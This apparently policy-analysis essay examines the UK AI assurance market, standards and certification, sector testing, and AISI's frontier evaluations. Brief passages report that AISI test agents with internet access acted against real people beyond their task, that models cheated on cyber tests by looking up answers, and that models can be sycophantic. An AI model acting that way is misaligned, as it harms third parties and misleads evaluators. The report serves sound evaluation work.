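The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. It put their gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services they buy in) at about £1.01 billion in 2024. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* gives a figure of around 12,500 for employment. The average company would therefore employ about 24 people on assurance and add a little under £2 million in value a year.

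The government acknowledged that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. The technology news site DIGIT reports that AI developers provide many of the services, which raises doubts about independence and rigour. The £1.01 billion figure therefore doesn't show how much third-party assurance buyers can get.

Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, wrote in the roadmap's foreword that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. In its earlier analysis, the government had forecast just over £6.53 billion for 2035, which would take growth of about 18% a year. Some later articles give 2030 as the year for the £18.8 billion figure, which would take growth of more than 60% a year.

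Clark did not explain how the forecast was calculated, and no public account of the method has been found. She did state its main assumption, that the country addresses the "barriers to widespread AI adoption". This makes the forecast a weak argument for putting assurance first. Supporters say that better assurance will lead more organisations to adopt AI, but the forecast assumes wider adoption and estimates how much assurance would follow. It shows how large the assurance market might become if adoption grew for any reason, including cheaper or more reliable AI.

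### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The other members include UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how data and AI affect society. techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

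The consortium has three main tasks in its first year. The first is to write a voluntary code of ethics covering assurers' conduct, independence and accountability, and to work out how assurers can show that they follow it, probably through a professional register. The second is to write a skills framework that draws on neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. The third is to map the information assurers need for different kinds of work. For example, an assurer who tests a chatbot only from the outside needs less information from the supplier than one who checks how the supplier chose its training data.

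BCS also lists work on data standards compatible with those of the EU and the US, and on the long-term shape of the profession, including whether members should be certified or just registered. techUK expects professional certification to begin with AI auditing, which it considers the most mature part of the market.

Because the code is voluntary, the consortium could presumably remove a dishonest assurer from its register but could not stop it from trading. The register will therefore protect buyers only if they ask for proof of registration. Investors and insurers could help by insisting on it.

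None of the consortium's first-year products is a test method. techUK says BCS leads on the profession, while NPL and AISI take on innovation and measurement. The skills framework is due by about mid-2027, but the Centre's contract runs until 2030, so the consortium may have to define what a competent tester of language models knows before NPL has settled how to test them.

### From a standard to a certificate

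A buyer who cannot judge a test can still rely on a certificate if other people have done the judging at each stage. The process begins with a published standard, in which experts agree on requirements precise enough for an outsider to check. International AI standards come mostly from a joint committee of two bodies, ISO and IEC, and firms can look them up in the AI Standards Hub's database. The entry for *ISO/IEC 5338:2023*, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, also lists documents on terminology, risk management, impact assessment and software quality. Some appear under several names. For example, the guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, is also called BS EN ISO/IEC 23894 because the European and British standards bodies have adopted it.

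The main AI standard for certification so far is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its work on AI. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, and a careful company chooses an accredited one. UKAS assesses certifiers of management systems against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025), BSI was the first certifier to obtain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and it already had accreditation from the Dutch equivalent, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA).

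The certifier's auditors then read the company's documents, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. The company has to correct any serious failing they find. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to issue the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. A buyer should check which standard the certificate names, which parts of the company it covers, and whether the certifier was accredited for that standard.

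If a housing association's chatbot supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the association can be fairly confident that the supplier assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them. But the certificate doesn't show how often the chatbot gives tenants the wrong notice period.

For a certificate to cover the chatbot's accuracy, a measurement protocol would have to go through the same stages. A standards committee would publish the protocol, UKAS would accredit laboratories to use it, and one of them would test the chatbot and report a result with its uncertainty. The certifier would also need a pass mark and a rule for close cases. In the earlier example, the chatbot scored 85%, plus or minus 7 points, against a pass mark of 80%. It would fail under a strict rule, because its true accuracy might be 78%, but pass under a lenient rule that considers only the score. Buyers could not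 compare certificates from two certifiers that used different rules.

### What BSI's three schemes certify

BSI is the UK's national standards body and also sells certification. On 16 October 2026, a week after NPL's call closed, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that BSI had launched three schemes (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). BSI's website has a page for a service on each of these subjects, but only one of the three services offers a certificate.

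| BSI service | What BSI examines | Criteria | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and supporting evidence | EU AI Act | Certificate |
| Large language models | The performance and outputs of a model the client has adapted | Defined, measurable criteria | Assessment |
| Risk management | How well the client controls the risks of one AI product | NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | Assessment |

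The certificate is for makers of systems that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive characteristics or try to recognise their emotions. These makers must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act before they can sell in the EU (BSI, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*). In March 2026, the Dutch accreditor gave BSI temporary accreditation to assess them (BSI, 2026). The assessment relies heavily on documents, which can include the maker's own test results. The Act provides for the certifier to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the maker's.

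The service for language models is closer to what the housing association needs. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers independent technical testing of a model in realistic uses, but does not name the criteria or a common test method. *About AI Performance*, which describes BSI's general testing service, is more specific and names six ISO/IEC documents. Three are technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. A fourth covers the performance of classification models rather than chatbots. Clients of the general service receive a "Confirmation Letter", according to a BSI leaflet (2025).

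BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* is for products that the law does not require anyone to assess. It covers how the maker identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, so it is more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the whole organisation. Both documents it uses are voluntary guidance, which probably explains why BSI calls the result an assessment.

A hurried buyer could misread these offers. On all three pages, BSI advertises that it is "triple accredited" for ISO/IEC 42001, by American, Dutch and British accreditors. That is true, but the accreditation covers BSI's competence to certify management systems, not to test a chatbot.

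### Certificates without agreed measures

Critics of certifying early fear that it will certify paperwork. A supplier could have a certified management system, a complete risk register and a favourable report from a registered assurer, and still sell the housing association a chatbot that gets 15% of answers wrong. Tenants would be no better off, and the association might check the answers less carefully because of the certificate.

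Some evidence supports this worry. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) summarises a May 2026 report in which the Institute found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance are effective. It also found that many organisations still rely on self-assessment. Even an assurer with an excellent code of ethics could use a flawed tool in good faith. Werner's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation to Build Trusted AI Assurance* (2025), an article for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, cites the government roadmap's figure that up to 38% of AI governance tools may rely on flawed metrics.

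The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know the field for their discussion paper *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025). The interviewees agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each or how to apply it. They supported certification for professionals but disagreed about who should provide it, and some warned that it might not make practice consistent enough to improve results. Some also found that standards narrow an assurer's work in practice. An auditor with a fixed list of requirements has little reason to look for dangers that are not on it.

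Groves and colleagues can use their 15 interviews to show where practitioners disagree, but not whether certified assurers do better work. They conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet", but still favour building a profession. One of their seven recommendations is a modular certificate with separate tracks, because assuring AI for a bank requires different knowledge from assuring it for a social media company. They also want standards for particular types of system alongside general ones, and training that explains to clients how assurance helps their business.

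Groves and colleagues also define independence more strictly than the UK government does. They call an assurer third-party only if it has no contract with the organisation under review, for example because a public body appointed it. A firm hired by a chatbot supplier is second-party on this definition, even if it had no part in building the chatbot. Much of the work the government hopes to expand would also be second-party. In such work, a strict assessor risks losing the client to a more lenient one, a pressure that accreditation is meant to limit.

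Supporters of an early start reply that organisations are buying AI now, and that waiting for perfect measures would leave them relying on the supplier's word alone. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers (National Technology News, *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*). BSI has an interest in saying this because it sells the alternative, but the danger is real where anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Audits of procedures also catch some serious faults. If the housing association relies on a member of staff to reread the routine repair queue every morning, an auditor can check whether she does so without any new measurement science.

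This reply is strong for claims about people and procedures but much weaker for claims about performance. BCS compares AI assurers to financial auditors, who independently verify a company's accounts. But auditors work with detailed accounting rules that define profit and debt, and an assurer certifying a chatbot's accuracy has no equivalent rules. It would be reasonable to develop the profession now and hold back performance certificates until a common method exists. On that view, the Centre could help the market most by writing protocols for tests that firms already sell, such as BSI's assessment of adapted language models.

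## The case for starting where AI is used

People who would start where AI is used want testing problems to come from the decisions its users face. A hospital may need to know whether software can clear some chest scans without a second reader. A bank may need to know whether it can let software close fraud alerts, and an electricity network whether to trust an AI forecast of tomorrow's demand. A test that firms already sell may not help anyone make a decision, even if it has a good protocol.

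They argue that a test result holds for particular conditions, which often differ from the user's. CDDO warns public bodies that a system may work well in a laboratory and fail in real use. In July 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute considered laboratory evaluations of advanced AI models useful but incomplete, and recommended evaluations specific to the context, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

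### How the setting changes the result

The housing association's software for sorting repair requests shows how much the setting can matter. In the trial, it caught 90 of the 100 urgent requests and wrongly labelled 40 others urgent, so 69% of its urgent labels were right.

Suppose a second landlord, with newer homes, buys the same software, and it makes errors at the same rates. Only 20 of this landlord's 1,000 requests are urgent. The software catches 18 of them and wrongly marks about 44 of the other 980 as urgent, so only 29% of its urgent labels are right. If about seven in ten urgent call-outs are false alarms, staff may soon stop hurrying to send a plumber.

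Human oversight also affects how many urgent requests are caught. At the first landlord, a member of staff rereads the routine queue, which would hold 870 of the 1,000 trial requests, including ten of the 100 urgent ones. If she spots eight of those ten, the association as a whole would catch 98% of urgent requests. If she starts to skim after a quiet winter and spots only three, it would catch 93%. A laboratory that tested the software alone would report 90% in both cases.

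A third landlord with similar homes and staff could probably rely on the first landlord's results. Research is needed to establish how often test scores carry over into use, but a buyer at least needs to know which differences to look for.

### What banks know about the AI they buy

Some of the best figures on what AI users lack come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers the fourth survey of the industry about AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. The results appear in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on the *Financial Times*. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these bought-in systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's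 assurances.

About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they assessed themselves. Even if they were a random sample of the industry, the 24% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Firms that understand their AI well may also have been more willing to answer, in which case the true share is lower. Still, no plausible correction for these problems would raise the share above half.

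According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and reported in April 2026 that the firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. Neither finding shows whether firms lack a good test, the staff to run it, or enough access to the supplier's system.

Banks have responded by limiting what AI may do. In the survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades within the next year. Most of these firms therefore depend on employees to catch an agent's mistakes, and a test of the agent alone does not measure how well employees do this.

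Some risks appear only when several AI systems interact. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI trading programs responded repeatedly to each other's moves and could end up manipulating prices without communicating. A laboratory that tested each program separately might find nothing wrong.

The FCA has begun to gather evidence from real use through AI Live Testing, a scheme in which it works with firms that are ready to deploy AI. *AI in financial services* (2026), which the FCA published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, partly from this scheme. Examples like these could help the Centre find out where firms' tests fall short.

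However, users may not be the right people to do the testing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes harms from particular uses, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. That supports looking at AI where people use it. But the committee also found that organisations deploying AI often have fewer resources than its developers and are not in the best position to identify risks. If the Centre designed tests only for users to run, the work could fall to organisations less able to do it than developers.

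### Energy, medicines and public services

Regulators and officials have started their own work on testing, with differing focuses. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, proposes good practice guidance in its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. AI assurance here means how an energy company satisfies itself and others that an AI system can be trusted, which is broader than any single test. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a techUK paper on essential services, also goes beyond testing to cover trust, accountability and skills.

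Energy companies will still need tests that suit their own decisions. Suppose a network operator uses AI to forecast demand. A low average error over the year would be of little use if the forecast failed on the coldest evening, when a shortfall could cause power cuts. The operator would want to know the error on cold evenings, and may have records of only a few dozen.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is asking about a narrower and more scientific problem. In September it opened its own call for evidence on using AI to assess whether medicines are safe, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026). The call is part of a programme named Beyond ADMET. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, or what the body does with a drug and whether the drug does harm.

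The MHRA wants to know what obstacles people face in validating models, getting data and meeting regulations. To validate a model that predicts liver damage, for example, a company would compare the model's predictions with known results for compounds that were not in the training data. This is close to ordinary measurement, because a laboratory or a clinical trial can establish whether a compound damages the liver. The hard part may be getting enough results, since drug companies have commercial reasons to keep data on failed compounds private.

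Organisations can respond until 22 December, including those that do not yet use AI in this work. The MHRA will use the answers to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try new methods. NPL's broader call did not link its questions to a specific next step like this one.

AI tools for hospitals raise a different problem, because their performance can change after a hospital starts using them. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, makes recommendations for future regulation. The government will accept all 44 of the commission's proposals, including continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). A hospital that replaces its scanners or starts to serve an older population could then notice if its software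 began to miss more tumours, but it would need a test that it can repeat cheaply on its own patients.

The testing framework for government teams covers the most ground. Officials from across government discussed it at a workshop in March 2025, and CDDO published a trial version that June. It lists 21 qualities that teams should consider, from accuracy on the assigned task to security and accessibility, and sets out 11 principles:

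- test in conditions that reflect real use;
- check the quality and diversity of the data;
- test how the system behaves when it works unattended;
- retest when the model or its data changes;
- match the amount of testing to the risk;
- check that people can explain or interpret the outputs;
- treat ethical problems as risks to test for;
- look for unintended behaviour;
- make sure the system fails safely;
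- measure speed and resilience as well as accuracy;
- build in quality from the start.

Several of these concern the people around the system. To test autonomy, for example, teams run a system outside the conditions it was designed for and check that it hands over to a human at the right moment. They also consider whether people with dyslexia or learning disabilities can use it. Teams would learn little about either from a supplier's benchmark score for the underlying model.

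*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives teams guidance to adapt and lets them set their own performance targets. Two departments could therefore test whether their chatbots hand difficult cases to staff, but use different cases and definitions of "difficult". A minister could not tell from the results which chatbot was safer. The Centre could write a common protocol for this test, knowing from the start that public bodies had a use for it.

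### Defence and its older testing habits

The armed forces tested dangerous equipment long before they had AI, so defence is a good place to see whether experience in a sector makes AI testing easier. Karner, Knack and colleagues wrote *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026) for a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, though Imperial College London published it. The study drew on 15 interviews with people in government and industry.

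They found that defence has long experience of testing technology in high-risk environments. The company QinetiQ, for instance, tests and evaluates equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence organisations assess safety and performance in general, but described their AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". The ministry lacks in-house experts and has limited secure computing and data infrastructure. The way it buys equipment is also poorly suited to AI. One interviewee said that an organisation that bought AI models the way it buys tanks would "get one model a decade".

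The intelligence agencies seem to be further ahead. They adopted AI early, when there were few outside assurers to hire, and had the skills to build their own processes. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, developed a tool called Bailo that stores AI models and a record of each one. Reviewers check each record twice, once for technical problems and once against policy. One interviewee thought that the national security sector generally did AI assurance well. These are insiders' opinions, but they suggest that AI skills matter more than a long tradition of testing.

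Karner and colleagues favour work on the needs of particular sectors, since a system that monitors online content needs different minimum standards from one that helps soldiers use force. They warn that a national AI laboratory with no explicit focus on defence and security might test individual commercial models and miss the risks of connecting them to other equipment. Interviewees had noticed that assurance firms concentrate on frontier AI, while defence and security organisations need to check a wider range of systems.

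According to the same interviews, government buyers often struggle to explain what assurance they need, and some people assume that any system the government buys has already been assured. The Centre might therefore have to watch people use an AI system, not just ask them about it, before it could identify a useful testing problem.

NPL had a clearer starting point when it tested live facial recognition for the police, with a private company as its subcontractor. The police had to decide whether and how to use the technology, so the testers had a clear idea of what to measure.

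### What the call may leave out

One could object to the call's technical scope because a system's safety often depends on people. For example, a respondent whose overworked staff approved whatever the software suggested might have been unsure whether NPL wanted to hear about that problem.

No published criticism of the call on these grounds has come to light, but research by the Ada Lovelace Institute supports the concern. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes the Institute's study of tools that transcribe social workers' conversations, which found that social workers differed greatly in how long they spent checking the transcripts. The same tool will lead to an accurate case record if a social worker corrects every error, and perhaps a dangerous one if the transcript is filed unread. Some managers also implied that they might use any time saved to give social workers more cases, which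 could leave less time for checking.

Parker was introducing a briefing that the Institute published in May 2026 on whether AI makes the public sector more productive. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) lists the briefing's recommendations, including tracking error rates and service quality as well as time and cost. The briefing does not test whether human oversight works. Think Digital Partners appears to have summarised the same briefing as a report on AI governance, so the assurance findings it attributed to the Institute are doubtful. The briefing does support the wider point that an AI tool's effects depend heavily on the workforce, the data and the organisation.

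Some kinds of oversight can be measured. Suppose the housing association slips 50 old reports of gas leaks into the routine queue over a winter, and the member of staff who rereads the queue spots 40. Her detection rate is 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. She may read more carefully when leaks keep turning up, so her usual rate is probably lower. NPL's scientists are well qualified to design such a test. They have less to offer on whether her manager gives her enough time, or whether anyone acts on what she finds.

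Crick noticed a smaller problem with the form. Its list of sectors had no category for the creative industries, media, sport, or culture and heritage, so people in these fields had to choose "Other". He thought their evidence was just as relevant. But if NPL sorts the responses by sector, a museum that uses AI to catalogue photographs will be grouped with a football club that uses it to predict injuries, and NPL could easily overlook a complaint shared by several museums. It can avoid this by reading the "Other" responses individually.

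### What £10.5 million can cover

The main reply to both objections is that the Centre has to choose. If it divided its £10.5 million equally among ten sectors over four years, each would get about £260,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three researchers and little else. The MHRA, Ofgem and the FCA also know their industries better than NPL does. The Centre would add more by working on problems that these regulators share but none has a strong reason to solve alone.

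Many testing problems are shared across sectors. A rare liver reaction, a forecast that fails in a cold snap and a missed gas leak all leave testers with too few cases, and the same statistical methods could help with each. Shared suppliers are another reason to work across sectors. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. If many organisations use the same underlying model, one laboratory could test it thoroughly, and each organisation could add a smaller test with its own data and staff.

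This reply is persuasive about money, but a method is only useful if it fits the decisions people make. NPL says it wants reliable evidence about how systems perform in practice, and its principles from the Bushy House meeting already favour measuring real-world effects. It could act on both by starting with a decision that many sectors face. Hospitals, banks and landlords all use, or are considering, software that selects which cases people will examine closely. In each, the important quantity is the share of serious cases that nobody notices in time. A protocol for measuring that share would be useful to all three, and it should cover the work of the people who check the software.

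## The case for starting with the most capable AI systems

People who would begin with frontier AI argue that the harder and more urgent problems lie with general-purpose models, especially agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and code. Software that sorts cases, by contrast, has a narrow job, and testers can list its possible mistakes in advance. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs a specific task. The committee also warns that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

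The main way the housing association's sorting tool can fail is by putting a repair request in the wrong queue. The model behind the association's chatbot may also be able to write software, explain chemistry or, with the right tools, attack a computer network. Nobody can write a test for every use of such a model. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the tester may have given the model poor instructions.

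Unlike a thermometer, an AI agent can do harm while someone is testing it. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. By then it had tightened the controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them.

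Tests of frontier AI also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trends. Suppose the doubling time is four months and the best models can complete tasks that would take an expert two hours. If a laboratory built a test whose hardest task would take an expert 16 hours, models would complete that task within a year. If a standards committee took two years to approve the test, models would by then be able to complete 128-hour tasks.

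AISI's finding comes from one narrow set of cyber tasks, so other tests may last longer. Testing methods also stay useful longer than test questions. The formula for sampling uncertainty is the same however hard the questions are, and a good procedure for checking markers will still work after any particular benchmark is obsolete. Rapid progress is therefore a strong argument against spending years on a fixed set of tasks, but a weaker one against measurement science in general.

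### What AISI tests

AISI began in November 2023 as part of DSIT. Its first sets of tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents acting on their own, the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests, and effects on society. The methods vary with the risk. For cyber-attacks, AISI has agents attempt a long series of steps on simulated networks, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of these simulations. To study persuasion, AISI ran experiments with more than 76,000 people. In October 2026 it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer less protection.

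AISI mostly wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands or outside human control. NPL's task is to help others produce comparable results. The two aims can require different figures from the same test. If a model breaks into a simulated company network on 10% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once, which is the figure that matters for security. A tenant usually asks the housing association's chatbot a question only once, so the association needs the success rate for a single attempt.

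However, AISI's work overlaps a good deal with NPL's programme. AISI says its role includes making evaluation "more scientific and reliable". It has developed statistical methods for judging how reliable AI markers are, and a tool that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. It has also shown that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power. In NPL's terms, the computing budget is part of the measurand, so two laboratories that set different limits are measuring different things.

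The contract's emphasis on highly capable systems adds to the overlap. NPL seems to have recognised this, since it invited a deputy director of AISI to speak at the Centre's launch.

### The International Network's best practice

AISI also works on common methods with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected a stronger emphasis on measurement, and the UK became coordinator at the same time.

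The Network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score, often by having a second AI model mark the answers. It gives advice on four matters relevant to the Centre's work.

Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they choose a test. They should then define the ability they want to measure and explain why the test measures it. A benchmark that helps someone choose between two chatbots may be useless for judging whether a model could help a hacker. Evaluators of frontier models should also check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too highly for it to separate them.

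To measure a model's best performance, an evaluator may need to adapt the instructions to each model, because instructions that work well for one may work badly for another. To measure typical performance, the evaluator should imitate the conditions of ordinary use. In both cases, the evaluator should score every model by the same rules.

Evaluators should adjust their instructions on different questions from those they use for the final result. NAAIMES considers reusing the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions to explore, 70–80% to tune the instructions, and 20–30% for the final test. A smaller final test makes the score less precise. If the laboratory in the earlier example kept only 50 of its 200 questions for the final test, the sampling uncertainty in the chatbot's 85% score would rise from about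 plus or minus 5 points to plus or minus 10. A laboratory with few questions should probably collect more before it starts tuning.

Evaluators should keep full transcripts of the model's answers and the marker's judgements, and read them, especially where the model failed or did something odd. An average score doesn't show whether a model lacked the ability, misunderstood the instructions, refused a harmless request or cheated, for example by looking up the answers online. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests in 2026. If there are too many transcripts to read, another AI model can search them, but people should check a sample of its findings.

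A reported result should include a figure for its uncertainty. Evaluators should also record the model's version, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company was running the model. The company is easy to overlook, but two companies can run the same model differently, and one version may perform noticeably worse.

NPL would agree with nearly all of this. The main difficulty for a metrologist is secrecy. Another laboratory can repeat a test only if it has the questions, but publishing questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous material. Trusted laboratories could presumably share such questions privately, although few private assurance firms would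 qualify.

### What remains open about agents

The Network left agents out of the July document. It considers much of the advice relevant to them, but leaves three further problems to other publications: how reliable an agent is, how to design its scaffold, and how to set up its sandbox. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its progress. The sandbox is an isolated computer environment that stops the agent from affecting anything outside the test.

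Suppose the housing association wants an agent to handle the 20 steps of a repair, from the tenant's first message to the plumber's visit. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete about 67% of repairs correctly. With a better scaffold, it might notice and correct half of its mistakes, raising the figure to about 82%. The model is the same in both cases, so the association could not tell from the model's score alone which result to expect.

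Evaluators have to decide how realistic a sandbox can safely be. They cannot observe how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, but an agent with too much access may repeat what happened at AISI. Two laboratories that decide differently may get different scores for the same agent.

Members of the Network have worked on these problems for some time, including through a joint agent-testing exercise in 2025. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how. They plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. The best evidence that frontier testing has a gap in its methods is that the institutes that know most about it have not yet agreed on what to do. Several well-funded institutes are already working on that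 gap.

On 12 October 2026, three days after NPL's call closed, AISI published guidance for frontier developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It finds that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. Most of the testing NPL describes gives a buyer evidence about a product. If an agent can cause harm inside the company that is training it, a test of the finished product comes too late. AISI hopes to establish best practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, and this practice could later inform formal standards.

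### Whether AISI should anchor UK assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should anchor the assurance market and that no other public body is currently better placed to do so. They start from Inspect, AISI's free, open-source software for testing AI models, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If Inspect became the industry standard, a new firm would not have to build its own tools and could hire people who already knew the software. AISI has been moving in this direction. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook with more of its software for organisations that want to build their own testing platforms.

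Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure, where they expect some buyers to need a domestic assurer. UKAS could then certify firms against those requirements, which would serve as the kind of written standard the market lacks.

AISI has obvious strengths for the job, with three years' experience of testing the newest models, working software, and far more money than the Centre. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri overstate its role in the market so far. They say an ecosystem that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park created 12,500 jobs. That figure is the government's estimate for the whole UK assurance market, so it does not show how many of the jobs are connected to AISI.

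They also acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, which now covers security research, and that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff. AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for early access to their models, which it lost for 17 days in autumn 2026, so it might find it awkward to set the requirements by which assurance firms judge those developers.

NPL does not depend on frontier developers in this way, and its contract already covers support for the assurance market. Its work would still be needed if Inspect were widely used, because laboratories that shared the software would still need a common protocol. If every laboratory used Inspect, a fault in it could also shift all their results in the same direction, making their close agreement misleading. Someone would have to check the software against an independent method, which is familiar work for a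 metrology institute.

NPL was a reasonable choice for the assurance market as a whole, where most buyers need comparable results more than expertise in cyber-attacks. The choice is harder to justify for agents, since NPL's most detailed published guidance concerns classification models. If the Centre wants to work on agents, it will need AISI's help.

### The objection from ordinary buyers

Most organisations buy AI for ordinary work, and frontier risk tests reveal little about how well it will do that work. A landlord learns almost nothing about the quality of a chatbot's advice on notice periods from the underlying model's score on a simulated cyber-attack. The score may not even apply to the product the landlord is buying, because testers trying to find the most a model can do may turn off its safeguards, tailor the instructions to the task and give it a lot of computing power.

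Ordinary buyers could also wait a long time for standards if frontier AI came first. In March 2025, AISI's director said people should not expect mature standards for the AI applications then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technologies (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That may fairly describe how developers think, but a hospital choosing software this year cannot wait for the technology to settle.

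Supporters of starting with frontier systems can reply that the distinction between frontier and ordinary AI is becoming less clear, because many ordinary products run on frontier models. Some of AISI's research applies to these products. In April 2026, AISI reported that the way people phrase a message affects how sycophantic a model is. A tenant who writes "I only need to give two weeks' notice, don't I?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks how much notice to give. The association could check this by putting each test question to the chatbot in both forms.

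Most of the financial firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey already use agents, so the problems the Network left open now extend beyond frontier laboratories. But those firms mostly keep their agents under close control, so they probably first need a test of how often an agent gets routine work right and whether its supervisor notices when it doesn't.

The Centre's budget is too small to reproduce AISI's work on dangerous abilities, and the Centre would gain little by trying. It could contribute more by testing the reliability of agents, which matters to both AISI and ordinary buyers. For example, two laboratories could each run the same agent ten times on the same 50 repair jobs and compare how often it succeeded. If their results differed by more than the stated uncertainty, they could swap scaffolds and sandboxes to find out why.

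## Whether AI tests measure what they claim and hold up in use

If two laboratories test the same agent and get the same score, this shows that the test is repeatable. Both could still be measuring the wrong thing, and the agent could do badly once a landlord starts using it. How often this happens strongly affects how the Centre should spend its money. Making AI tests more precise is worthwhile if most of them already measure something useful, but if many don't, the Centre should first find out what users need to know.

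### What a score stands for

Suppose a firm tests the housing association's chatbot on 500 questions from housing law exams. The chatbot gets 92% right, plus or minus about 2 points, and a second laboratory reports nearly the same figure. The firm calls this a score for "housing advice", but the exam measures knowledge of the law, which is only part of giving advice. An adviser also has to find out the facts, which an exam question supplies. If a tenant writes "he says I've got to be out by Friday", a good adviser would ask who "he" is and what kind of tenancy she has.

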